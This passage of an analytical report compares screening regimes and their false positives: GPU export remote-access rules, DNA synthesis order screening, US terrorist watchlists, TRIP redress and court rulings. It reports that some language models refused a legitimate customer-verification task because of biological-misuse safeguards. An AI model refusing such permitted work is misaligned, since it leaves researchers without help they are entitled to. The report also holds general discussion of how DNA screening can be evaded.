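The sellers' condition is the simplest to apply and the furthest from anything the law requires, but it makes sense for them. A seller that misses a prohibited customer risks penalties and the loss of its business. If it wrongly refuses a neocloud, it can sell the chips to someone else, perhaps at a slightly lower price. In the rule for when a flag is worth it, the seller's m is therefore large and its c is close to zero, so it refuses on very little evidence. The neocloud and its customers bear most of the cost of a wrong refusal.

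The law's wording gives sellers the same incentive. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, adds that the 12 million TPP can be spread over several "linked" data centres that share work, and that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier deals. A careful seller may decide that declining a doubtful sale is safer than trying to work out whether it is legal.

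Nvidia has reportedly started asking neoclouds for lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to The Information, and Nvidia has not published the requirement. If the report is accurate, Nvidia may have the name of a company that rents a few chips in Norway and has never dealt with Nvidia.

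The only figure so far for the rule's overall cost is second-hand. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, and reported that banks had put related loans on hold. Much of that total is presumably business the government wanted to stop, so it doesn't measure false positives. The firm also estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, so the problem the rule addresses is large.

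### Who can contest a decision

The compute thresholds apply to perhaps a few dozen developers. Nearly all of them could hire a lawyer, and in the EU they have a right to argue their case before a decision. The remote-access rule affects every data centre that wants advanced chips and everyone who rents from those data centres. The agency issued the rule without asking for comments first (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

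A small customer that fails one of these checks has almost no remedy. Under the rule, the exporter or the data centre needs the licence, so a start-up with a Chinese parent company depends on its provider to decide that applying is worth the effort. If a seller refuses a neocloud because it has a few Chinese customers, there is no government decision to appeal.

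## Screening of DNA synthesis orders

Makers of synthetic DNA were checking orders and customers long before AI companies tried to do the same. A researcher who needs a gene can send a supplier its sequence, the order of its chemical units (bases, or nucleotides), and receive the physical DNA by post. Laboratories use synthetic DNA for vaccines, diagnostic tests and crop research. It could also let someone build a virus without a sample of it. Scientists first built the poliovirus genome this way in 2002, for $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

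In 2009, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders. The consortium had 34 members by 2024. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nearly all the customers the industry has flagged were presumably harmless.

### How a supplier checks an order

The details vary between suppliers, but a full check has five steps. Two useful accounts are *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), written at the American supplier Twist Bioscience, and *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026).

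1. The supplier checks a new customer's name against watchlists, confirms where they work and that their e-mail address belongs to that institution, and asks what the research is for.
2. Software compares each order with a database of genes from regulated pathogens and toxins. As *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains, it compares both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes, because two different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.
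3. A specialist looks at the matches and decides whether they mean anything. The industry calls a stretch of DNA that could help cause serious harm a "sequence of concern".
4. If the order contains one, staff look for evidence that the customer has a good reason to want it. They search publications, patents and institutional records, and may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval.
5. The supplier ships the order, refuses it or reports it. Consortium members also alert each other to orders that cause significant concern.

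Consortium members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to recognised laboratories doing legitimate research, and they refuse to make any sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus.

Step 4 is a second check that adds new evidence, about the customer instead of the sequence.

### Why harmless orders match

Dangerous organisms have harmless relatives that share some of their genes. One is K-12, a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* used in laboratories all over the world. In a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two of six screening tools flagged a piece of K-12 DNA from a gene for an enzyme in the cell's basic energy metabolism. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the tools matched it to the same gene in disease-causing strains. Of the 50 K-12 pieces in the test, 17 were flagged by at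 least one tool, compared with only 16 of the 450 pieces from nine other harmless organisms.

Most screening lists name organisms, but many of a dangerous bacterium's genes are harmless. The test also included part of a gene from the bacterium that causes tularaemia. NIST had labelled it a sequence of concern because a database of virulence genes includes it, but one tool cleared it as an ordinary metabolic gene found in many harmless bacteria. This counted as a miss, though the tool was arguably right. Official guidance has never defined "housekeeping" genes, which every cell needs and suppliers usually exempt. According to *ADAPT*, an article about a research programme on detecting engineered pathogens, vague definitions produce false positives, and the expensive follow-up discourages other suppliers from screening.

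Sometimes the match is correct but the customer is harmless, as when a vaccine developer orders a gene from the Ebola virus. Researchers who test screening software don't count this as a false positive, much as Anthropic doesn't count blocks that follow its rules. The customer still has to wait and send documents. Better software would clear the *E. coli* order but not the vaccine developer's.

### Published error rates

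Laird and colleagues tested three tools whose software is open source (SecureDNA, SeqScreen and the Common Mechanism, now run by the Geneva organisation IBBIS) and three commercial ones (Aclid, FAST-NA Scanner and UltraSEQ). The test set contained 499 sequences of concern and 500 harmless ones, all unlabelled and nearly all 200 bases long. The published results identify the tools only by letter, so readers can't tell whether the commercial ones did better. The last two columns below apply the rates to 10,000 sequences, 100 of them of concern, which is closer to the mix in real orders.

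| Tool | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmless sequences flagged | Sequences of concern missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 0.2% | 40 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0 | 3.4 |
| C | 2.2% | 0.4% | 218 | 0.4 |
| D | 3.3% | 0.2% | 327 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.6% | 4.8% | 59 | 4.8 |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% | 20 | 0.2 |

Tools D and F missed equally few sequences of concern, but D flagged about 16 times as many harmless ones. A stricter threshold would normally catch more sequences of concern, so D's false flags look more like a database problem. An older version of one of the tools had misclassified at least 138 of the 999 sequences, mostly by flagging harmless ones. After its developers agreed on definitions with the other developers and updated its database, it performed as well as the rest. AI companies don't have an equivalent exercise in which developers run rival classifiers on the same blind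 test and then discuss the disagreements.

The test was easy because NIST chose sequences that it thought were clearly dangerous or clearly harmless. The sequences were also shorter than most genes. A gene of 3,000 bases contains 15 stretches of 200, so if errors were independent, tool D would flag about 40% of harmless genes of that length and tool F about 3%. Errors cluster in a few organisms, so the real rates would be lower for most customers and higher for those who work with *E. coli*.

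Screening tools give less consistent results on harder sequences. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compares four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences, including many from the uncontrolled relatives of controlled organisms. The four systems gave the same result for just over 80% of the sequences. For the rest, whether a harmless order is flagged can depend on which software the supplier uses.

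Software that looks for similarity can also miss a protein that AI has redesigned to look different while still working. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that existing tools couldn't reliably detect such redesigns of dangerous proteins, and that software patches greatly improved detection. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four patched tools on the same kind of redesigned sequence cut into short pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 bases without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. These results only cover detection. A patch that makes software accept looser matches could also make it flag more harmless proteins, so the tools also need testing on ordinary orders.

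### Length, matching and exemptions

Suppliers can adjust a screen in several ways besides moving its threshold.

Screening counts a match only if it reaches a minimum length. US guidance from 2010 set this at 200 bases, and the Department of Health and Human Services' 2023 version (HHS (2023)) recommended moving to 50 within three years. A stretch of 200 bases encodes about 66 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but one of 50 encodes only about 16, so a match is weaker evidence. In the NIST test, one tool flagged part of a harmless virus that infects bacteria because 63 bases of it resembled a protein from the chikungunya virus. A shorter minimum is useful despite the extra false flags because a laboratory can join short pieces into a gene. Diggans and Leproust suggested using a computer to work out what a customer could assemble from a batch of short pieces, then screening the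 result as if it were a gene. This would probably produce fewer false positives than judging each piece alone.

Screens also differ in what they compare an order with. A "best match" screen searches a large database of all kinds of organisms and flags an order only if its closest match is regulated. K-12 DNA should pass, since its closest match is K-12, but a harmful gene also passes if an unregulated organism has it. A screen that uses a curated list of hazards can catch that gene, though somebody has to decide what belongs on the list.

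*Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, meant to confirm with high confidence that an order is safe. Such a test can flag a great many harmless orders if its list doesn't cover the danger. In *CRC-Screen*, Hasan (2026) tested a list-based screen for toxins by removing one biological family at a time from its reference list and setting the threshold so that the screen would still miss very few toxins from that family. This required a threshold so low that the screen flagged every harmless sequence. Combining similarity with two other signals, including the votes of five language models, eliminated false flags for nine of the ten families. The experiment used only 200 toxins and relied on the descriptions attached to each sequence, which an attacker could presumably write to sound harmless.

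Exemptions lower the burden without changing the threshold for everyone. Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers could skip checking a customer's legitimacy when a sequence matched a regulated organism but posed no known risk (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) proposed exempting people too. The government would give approved screening companies a list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens, and researchers who had already shown a legitimate need would be exempt from later checks, as in the fast lane at American airports.

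A list of approved institutions is a form of verified access, but an institution's registration is weak evidence about each employee. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, which would have been on any such list. Acelas and colleagues mention a narrower version that approves a customer for particular sequences and repeats the verification periodically.

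### What a flag costs

Laird and colleagues put the usual share of flagged sequences below 5%. Acelas and colleagues cite earlier estimates that, for orders of more than 200 bases, comparing sequences costs £0.10 per order and checking customers' legitimacy costs £0.95. For a flagged order, the costs are £0.53 and £73. If nearly all spending on customer checks goes to flagged orders, about 1.3% of orders are flagged. A supplier with 100,000 orders a year would then spend about £95,000 checking the customers behind about 1,300 flagged orders.

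Most of that cost is skilled labour. Diggans and Leproust wrote in 2019 that commercial customer-screening products still needed a lot of manual review to clear false positives, and that setting up sequence screening and interpreting its matches day to day generally took someone with a PhD in bioinformatics. They gave no figures for either claim. The cost of screening an order stays roughly fixed as DNA gets cheaper, so screening makes up a growing share of the price.

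Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do the customer research more cheaply. They built profiles of 41 real researchers and paired each with an invented order for a sequence of concern. They then asked five language models and two human experts to check the customer's employer, type of institution, e-mail domain and sanctions status, and to find related work. The experts took 15.6 minutes per customer, which costs $14.04 at $54 an hour. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to research and sanctions databases, cost $1.18 per customer, including $1.08 for a human to review its report.

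Gemini passed 89.8% of the checks and the experts passed 79.7%, but some of those checks were for citing good sources. On whether to flag the customer, Gemini scored 90.2% and the experts 89.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 41 customers. The researchers had also refined the model's instructions repeatedly, while the experts had no training for the task. AI therefore seems to have done the job as well as the experts for about a twelfth of the cost.

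Neither was very accurate. Each customer required four flag decisions, and with a 10% error rate on each, about a third of customers would have at least one wrong decision if errors were independent. Acelas and colleagues want a human to keep making the final decision.

The saving of about $13, or roughly £10, may also matter less than it looks, because the estimated cost of each flagged order was £73. Much of the remaining cost is probably correspondence with customers, which the AI test left out, though the two figures come from different studies and may cover different work. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, couldn't take part in the test because their safeguards against biological misuse often led them to refuse the task.

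### Current rules in the US, the EU and the UK

Acelas and colleagues report that, as of July 2026, no country explicitly required DNA suppliers to check their customers. The US has since adopted a stricter policy, though it works through buyers.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders and customers | Issued 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
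| European Union | The proposed Biotech Act would require suppliers to check that customers have a legitimate need | Proposed December 2025, still a draft in July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | None yet, though the government's 2025 biological security strategy made mandatory screening a priority | Voluntary |

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the American policy. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases with NIST-verified software, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and send testers to try to get past the screens. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation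 can count against a whole university.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so its strictest duty falls on people who have already passed a university's hiring process and a grant review, which makes them among the least likely to be malicious. It will do more against attackers if suppliers decide to screen everyone, which is easier than running two systems. The biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. In the same article, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

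### What a refused customer can do

Customers whose DNA orders are refused don't appear to have any formal way to appeal. A DNA supplier is a private company that can decline a sale, and neither the old consortium protocol nor the published accounts of the American policy describe an independent body that could overturn a refusal. Nobody seems to publish how often suppliers refuse orders or reverse those refusals, so their overturn rate can't be compared with Anthropic's.

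The follow-up works partly like an appeal, but it happens before the decision. The customer can explain the project and send papers while the order is on hold, whereas a banned Claude user has to argue after losing the account. This only works if customers know what the problem is. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, describes a standard under which suppliers must tell customers when an order contains a sequence of concern. Scientists told Hovde and colleagues that their work is delayed because they often can't predict which sequences a supplier will flag or which documents would clear them. A refused customer can also go to another supplier, though a consortium member may already have warned that supplier.

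Under the new American policy, screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, perhaps without customers ever knowing, and suppliers will report the concerns they can't resolve. If the software reports every flagged order, a 1.3% flag rate on a million orders a year would produce 13,000 reports, nearly all about harmless people. NIST still has to set the procedures, and it could prevent many of these reports by having the software wait for an expert's review.

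A well-published academic at a known university is the easiest customer to clear. Students, technicians, start-ups that work in secret and researchers at institutions with little online presence take longer, and Acelas and colleagues warn that the delays could fall hardest on poorer countries. Eight of the 41 established researchers in their study had no institutional e-mail address, which the screeners were supposed to flag. Universities will probably respond to the new penalties by buying centrally and asking for more paperwork, and Esvelt expects much more work for biosafety officers.

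### Suppliers that don't screen, and desktop machines

Determined buyers may disguise an order or their identity, or look for a supplier that checks less carefully. Hovde and colleagues report an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. IFP's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without any questions. A 2025 study that sent test orders to many suppliers also suggested gaps in screening. Experts argued over its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies support the general finding.

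The share of orders screened is a poor guide to how hard screening is to evade. Honest customers go to the big suppliers, most of which screen, but an attacker can choose any of the roughly 200 suppliers in the world. IFP therefore measures the share of suppliers that screen. In its model of an attacker's choices, raising that share from 10% to 20% makes little difference, the benefit grows quickly above 50–60%, and about 80% would be enough to reduce the risk meaningfully.

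The model depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks suppliers at random has a 28% chance of getting the DNA on the first try and a 63% chance within three tries. But in more than half of those successes, an earlier supplier has flagged the attacker and may have told the police. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen gets the DNA on the first try. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one. It therefore advises against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The new American policy conflicts with that advice, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, so attackers can look for the ones that aren't.

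Some laboratories now own desktop machines that can make DNA on site, so they don't have to order it from a supplier. Under the new policy, machines that funded researchers buy may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the exempt machines remain open to misuse.

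### Would a uniform mandate remove the penalty for screening?

A supplier that screens strictly pays for staff, delivers later and loses some customers to competitors that don't screen. It gains very little, because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. In the rule for when a flag is worth it, a miss costs the supplier almost nothing, while a false flag costs it £73 and perhaps a customer. Chip sellers under the export rules are in the opposite position and refuse harmless buyers. An unregulated DNA supplier has reason to let nearly everything through, but many companies screen anyway, to their credit.

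Large American suppliers support a screening mandate for everyone partly because it would raise their competitors' costs to the same level as their own. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials also asked for a mandate in an open letter, published in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would create one. Clear rules might lower costs, because nearly all the suppliers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough.

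Sceptics worry about regulatory capture, in which big suppliers would use the rules to keep small ones out. Hovde and colleagues, who favour a mandate, reply that free screening software exists, that about four companies already dominate bulk DNA because of their scale, and that small firms mostly sell specialised products on which screening is a minor expense. Start-ups also often work closely enough with customers to know them already. This is convincing for specialised firms but less so for a small company selling ordinary DNA on thin margins, since free software does not reduce the £73 cost.

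A national mandate also can't bind suppliers abroad, though it can influence them. China has about a third of the world's gene-length suppliers, and by January 2026 only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the American framework. Some suppliers will screen to keep American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty.

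The usual evidence that mandatory screening would be worthwhile is a British analysis that found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million a year. If a pandemic would cost the UK £1 trillion, that benefit is equivalent to preventing one about every 4,800 years. Nobody can check such a rate against experience. But the mandate would still pay for itself if the benefits were a third of the estimate, so the case for it is reasonably strong even for people who think an attack is unlikely.

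Even if a mandate gave all suppliers the same screening costs, they would still compete on speed, and the easiest way to be fast is to screen as little as the rules allow, so a mandate needs inspections and test orders. Heavy penalties could also push suppliers into refusing too many orders, as with chips. Acelas and colleagues suggest that standards should set acceptable rates for both missed threats and false alarms. With its 2025 test, NIST proposed a pass mark of 95% detection and 75% overall accuracy on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, so a tool that caught every dangerous sequence could pass while flagging half of the harmless ones.

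## Airport watchlists and their redress process

The US government compares airline passengers with a list of suspected terrorists, much as DNA suppliers compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. Both screens can flag a harmless case because it resembles something on the list, as laboratory *E. coli* does, or because the list contains something it shouldn't. At airports, a traveller may be mistaken for a listed person, or an agency may have listed the traveller wrongly. The government has largely fixed the problem of mistaken identity but has made much less progress on wrongful listings.

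### Who is on the list

At the time of the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration's no-fly list had only 12 people on it. The government later merged its various lists into one terrorist watchlist, which the FBI-run Threat Screening Center maintains. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people and the Center accepts or rejects each nomination. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion that someone has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism, or in helping others commit it. This standard requires less evidence than police need for an arrest, and no judge reviews the evidence.

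| Part of the list | Who is on it | What it means for an American |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the standard and pose a threat of, for example, attacking an aircraft or the US homeland | Can't board any flight to, from or over the US |
| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further, secret criteria | Extra screening, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard | The same |
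| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the standard but not the criteria for the No Fly or Selectee lists | Possible immigration trouble for permanent residents |
| Exceptions | Associates of suspects, who don't meet the standard themselves | Possible loss of benefits such as faster airport screening |

The Center rejects few nominations. According to a government court filing, agencies nominated about 469,000 people in 2013, and it turned down roughly 1%.

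Agencies have good reason to nominate people freely. In December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. His father had warned a US embassy about him, and his name was in an intelligence database, but nobody had put him on the watchlist. An agency faces a public scandal if it leaves out a future attacker, but it rarely hears about the harmless people it lists. In the rule for when a flag is worth it, the agency's m is huge and its c is close to zero, as they are for the chip sellers who refuse harmless buyers.

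The list has grown accordingly. *Mislabeled as a Threat* (2023), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, put it at 150,000 records in 2004 and about 1.8 million in November 2022. One person can have several records, for example under different spellings. A January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, counted more than a million people on the list, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

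### How Secure Flight matches passengers

Airlines originally did the matching themselves, each with its own software and often using little more than a name. In 2004 airline staff repeatedly stopped Senator Ted Kennedy because a suspect had used the alias "T. Kennedy". In 2006 GAO reported that about half of the tens of thousands of possible matches sent to the Terrorist Screening Center since late 2003 were misidentifications. That count excludes the cases that airlines and other screeners resolved on their own.

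The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport security, took over the matching between January 2009 and November 2010 with Secure Flight. The TSA's rule in the Federal Register, *Secure Flight Program* (2008), requires airlines to collect every passenger's full name, date of birth and gender and send them about 72 hours before departure, or as soon as they can for later bookings. The system scores how closely each passenger matches a record on the list. Analysts review passengers who score above a threshold, and the TSA instructs the airline to issue a boarding pass, refuse one, or mark the passenger for extra screening.

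According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), TSA chooses the match threshold, how much each detail counts, and how far a spelling or birth date can differ and still match.

Matching on birth date as well as name lets a screening system flag far fewer harmless passengers while missing few extra suspects. Suppose a listed man shares his name with 1,000 harmless travellers whose ages are spread evenly over 70 years. A system that matches only names flags all 1,000. If it also requires a birth date within a year of his, it flags about 29, and if it requires the exact date, it will probably flag nobody but him. The listed man still matches if his record has the right date and he travels under his own identity, but GAO has repeatedly warned about passengers with false documents.

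TSA set Secure Flight to match birth dates within a range rather than exactly. Before launch, a contractor tested the system on invented passengers and an invented watchlist, counting a wider range of dates as matches than TSA did. By that measure, Secure Flight missed some listed people. TSA's intelligence officials decided that these misses were an acceptable risk and that a wider range would flag too many harmless passengers. This choice of threshold is unusually well documented, although the miss rate is secret.

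The extra data cost little. Congress had given the programme about $300 million by 2009, or about 4 cents a passenger over ten years at 700 million passengers a year, excluding running costs. Passengers also give up a little privacy, since everyone has to provide a birth date, but TSA must delete the data of people who don't match within seven days of their trip.

The published evidence on accuracy is less complete. TSA's *Secure Flight basics* reports that more than 99% of passengers are cleared before they reach the airport. With 2 million passengers a day, up to 20,000 may not be. GAO reported that the false positive rate in a January 2009 trial met TSA's target, but did not give the target. According to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), TSA's false positive rate covered only the No Fly and Selectee lists, and TSA did not regularly measure how many listed people the system missed. GAO later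 reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, had set up a way to record such misses. Some known errors were harmless. In 2012 TSA found that the system had failed to recognise some travellers approved for faster screening because they had booked with titles such as "Senator".

The better evidence comes from complaints, which show that mistaken matches have become very rare among Americans who ask for help.

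### Applying to DHS TRIP

DHS opened its Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, known as TRIP, in February 2007. Anyone can apply who has missed a flight or a border crossing, had extra screening, or suffered a violation of their civil rights or privacy while travelling, according to TSA, which runs the programme. The process has five steps:

1. The traveller fills in an online form and ticks the kinds of trouble they had.
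2. They send identity documents, which were due within 30 days according to DHS's *Step 3*, a guide for applicants archived in 2016.
3. TRIP staff check whether the trouble had anything to do with the watchlist. If it did, they pass the case to the Center, which consults the agency that nominated the person.
4. If the traveller was mistaken for somebody else, TSA adds them to a "Cleared List", and the border agency can create an override so that its officers stop pulling them aside.
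5. The traveller gets a letter and, where useful, a seven-digit redress number to enter when booking flights.

DHS (2010) wrote that many people with incomplete TRIP files never sent the missing documents, in effect abandoning their applications.

The redress process is a good remedy for a mistaken match. The traveller has the decisive evidence, a passport, and doesn't need to know anything about the person on the list. The redress number is then another piece of data, like a birth date, that distinguishes the two people. Redress works better under Secure Flight than it did before, when airlines used the Cleared List inconsistently and cleared travellers still had to prove who they were at the ticket counter.

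Soon after launch, TRIP received 500 to 600 requests a week, according to Business Travel News, or 26,000 to 31,000 a year. GAO counted roughly 20,000 requests from U.S. citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023, or about 11,000 a year. The two figures aren't comparable because the earlier one doesn't separate these groups from other travelers.

Only 289 of those 20,000 requests, or 1.5%, had any link to the watchlist. The rest came from people whom officers had stopped for other reasons. The Senate committee's staff counted at least 22 reasons for extra screening, and most of the selections that TSA makes in advance are random. If TSA picked 5% of passengers at random, and a million people each flew 20 times a year, it would pick about 75,000 of them three or more times. Many of them would reasonably suspect that they were on a list, but TRIP would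 have nothing to correct.

The 289 cases linked to the list ended as follows.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| On the list, no change | 171 |
| On the list, removed | 88 |
| On the list, moved to a less restrictive part | 9 |
| Never on the list, mistaken for someone who was | 21 |

Of about 20,000 applicants, 21 had been mistaken for a listed person and 268 were on the list. The review helped 97 of those 268, or 36%, more than three times the overturn rate for Anthropic's account bans. This is more alarming than reassuring, because over a third of the listed Americans who complained were on the list, or on a stricter part of it, without enough reason by the time of the review. Some may have belonged there at first, since GAO noted that a person can cut ties with a suspect or be cleared by new information.

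The 36% overturn rate covers only people who applied for redress, so it doesn't measure the share of all listings that are wrong. If about 6,000 Americans were on the list, fewer than 5% of them applied. If the same share of the rest were listed by mistake or at too high a level, more than 2,000 Americans in total should be removed from the list or downgraded. If the only mistakes were among applicants, the total is 97.

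Slow redress is also a problem. GAO recommended that the agencies agree on overall time frames for watchlist redress cases, because they had none. Someone who applies for redress and also sues gets faster attention, since the Center then gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any information that might change the person's status.

### Why agencies list the wrong people

In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List. In January 2005 police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport when she tried to fly. She sued, and the government fought the case for eight years before a judge established, in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), that the agent's mistake had put her on the list. Checking her birth date would not have helped, because the system had correctly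 matched her to her own entry.

Neglect is probably a more common cause of watchlist errors. A 2009 audit of the FBI's nominations by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI removed people from the list late in 72% of the closed cases reviewed and didn't remove them at all in 8%. In 15% of the terrorism investigations reviewed, it had also failed to nominate suspects who belonged on the list. A standard that was too strict or too lenient would produce mostly one kind of error, so finding both suggests poor record-keeping, which agencies can fix without letting more suspects through.

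Sixteen years later, GAO still found gaps in how the watchlist was maintained. It recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center, which handles nominations linked to international terrorism, start reviewing its nominations of Americans every year. It also recommended that the Threat Screening Center track whether it met its own schedule of reviewing listed Americans twice a year. GAO made 24 recommendations, and by August 2025 the agencies had carried out one.

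Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Muslim, Arab and South Asian Americans have complained for years that officers single them out, and the Senate committee's staff found that TSA and the border agency don't collect the data that would show whether the same people face repeated screening. Name matching probably adds to the problem, since a name transliterated from Arabic can be spelled many ways in English, and a system that accepts every spelling will match more harmless people.

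### Latif v. Holder

TRIP's early replies neither confirmed nor denied that a traveller was on the No Fly List. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents, several of them military veterans, challenged this in *Latif v. Holder*. They had received such replies after airlines refused to let them board, which left some of them stuck abroad.

In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown of the federal court in Oregon ruled that the redress process violated the plaintiffs' constitutional right to due process. Her reasoning was mostly about the risk of error, because the government was applying a low standard, reasonable suspicion, to a file that only one side had seen. A traveller who doesn't know the allegation can't point out that the agent has confused two cousins, or that a suspicious payment was a wedding present. Brown accepted that some of the evidence had to stay secret, but said the government could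 provide an unclassified summary or show the material to a lawyer with security clearance.

The government argues that secrecy is needed because a terrorist who learns he is on the list will change his behaviour or destroy evidence, and because disclosing the reasons might expose an informant. The first argument is weak for the No Fly List, because someone whom airlines keep turning away can work out why. It is stronger for the Selectee List, because travellers are also picked at random for extra screening, so a plotter who gets it can't be sure he is listed unless TRIP tells him.

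In October 2014 the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the No Fly List. Under a process revised the next year, Americans on the list whom an airline has refused to board can now confirm their listing through TRIP, ask for any reasons the government is willing to give, and submit evidence. The head of TSA makes the final decision. People on the Selectee List still get no confirmation.

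Few people use the new process. In the 22 months that GAO examined, nine Americans asked for more information about why they were on the No Fly List. The government moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when that period ended. One person took an appeal to the final stage and stayed on the list. Courts have since found the revised process constitutional, according to the Senate committee's staff.

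In GAO's table, the ordinary process removed 88 people, most of whom never learned why they were listed, so reviewing an old file again is valuable. Telling people the reasons still matters, because a review only catches mistakes that show up in the file, such as a closed investigation or an outdated tie. If an informant lied, the file looks fine, and only the accused person is likely to know what is wrong with it.

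### FBI v. Fikre

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, was on a business trip to Sudan in 2010 when, by his account, FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List. He says they questioned him about his mosque and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant, which he refused. He also says that the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

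Fikre sued in 2013. In 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that his removal had made it moot. An official later stated under oath that the government would not put him back on the list based on the information it had at the time.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *FBI v. Fikre* in March 2024. A defendant who stops doing something after being sued can end the case that way only by showing that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to happen again. The sworn statement covered what the government knew then, but not what would happen if Fikre did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. Since nobody had told him why he was on the list, he couldn't know what would put him back on it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote separately that the government need not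 always disclose classified information to win such an argument.

The ruling only allowed Fikre to continue his lawsuit and did not decide whether his listing was wrong. But it makes it harder for the government to avoid a judgment by quietly removing people from the list when they sue. Otherwise, the government could have kept correcting individual mistakes indefinitely without a judge examining how it made them.

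Judges are still almost the only people outside the security agencies who can decide an individual case. In TRIP, the agency that nominated someone helps review the nomination, the Center that accepted it reconsiders it, and TSA makes the final decision on the No Fly List. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is independent, but it reviews programmes and doesn't hear appeals. Within days of the Board publishing its watchlist report, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to open new investigations.

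## Behaviour detection and security checks at airports

Watchlists only cover people an agency already suspects. To find other attackers, TSA trained officers to look for signs of fear or deception in passengers, and it separately flagged people whose travel patterns looked suspicious. Both programmes have ended in their original form, and TSA never showed that either could identify terrorists.

### How SPOT worked

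TSA began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003 and started deploying it nationally in late 2006. By March 2010, about 3,000 behaviour detection officers worked at 161 airports, and the programme cost about $212 million a year.

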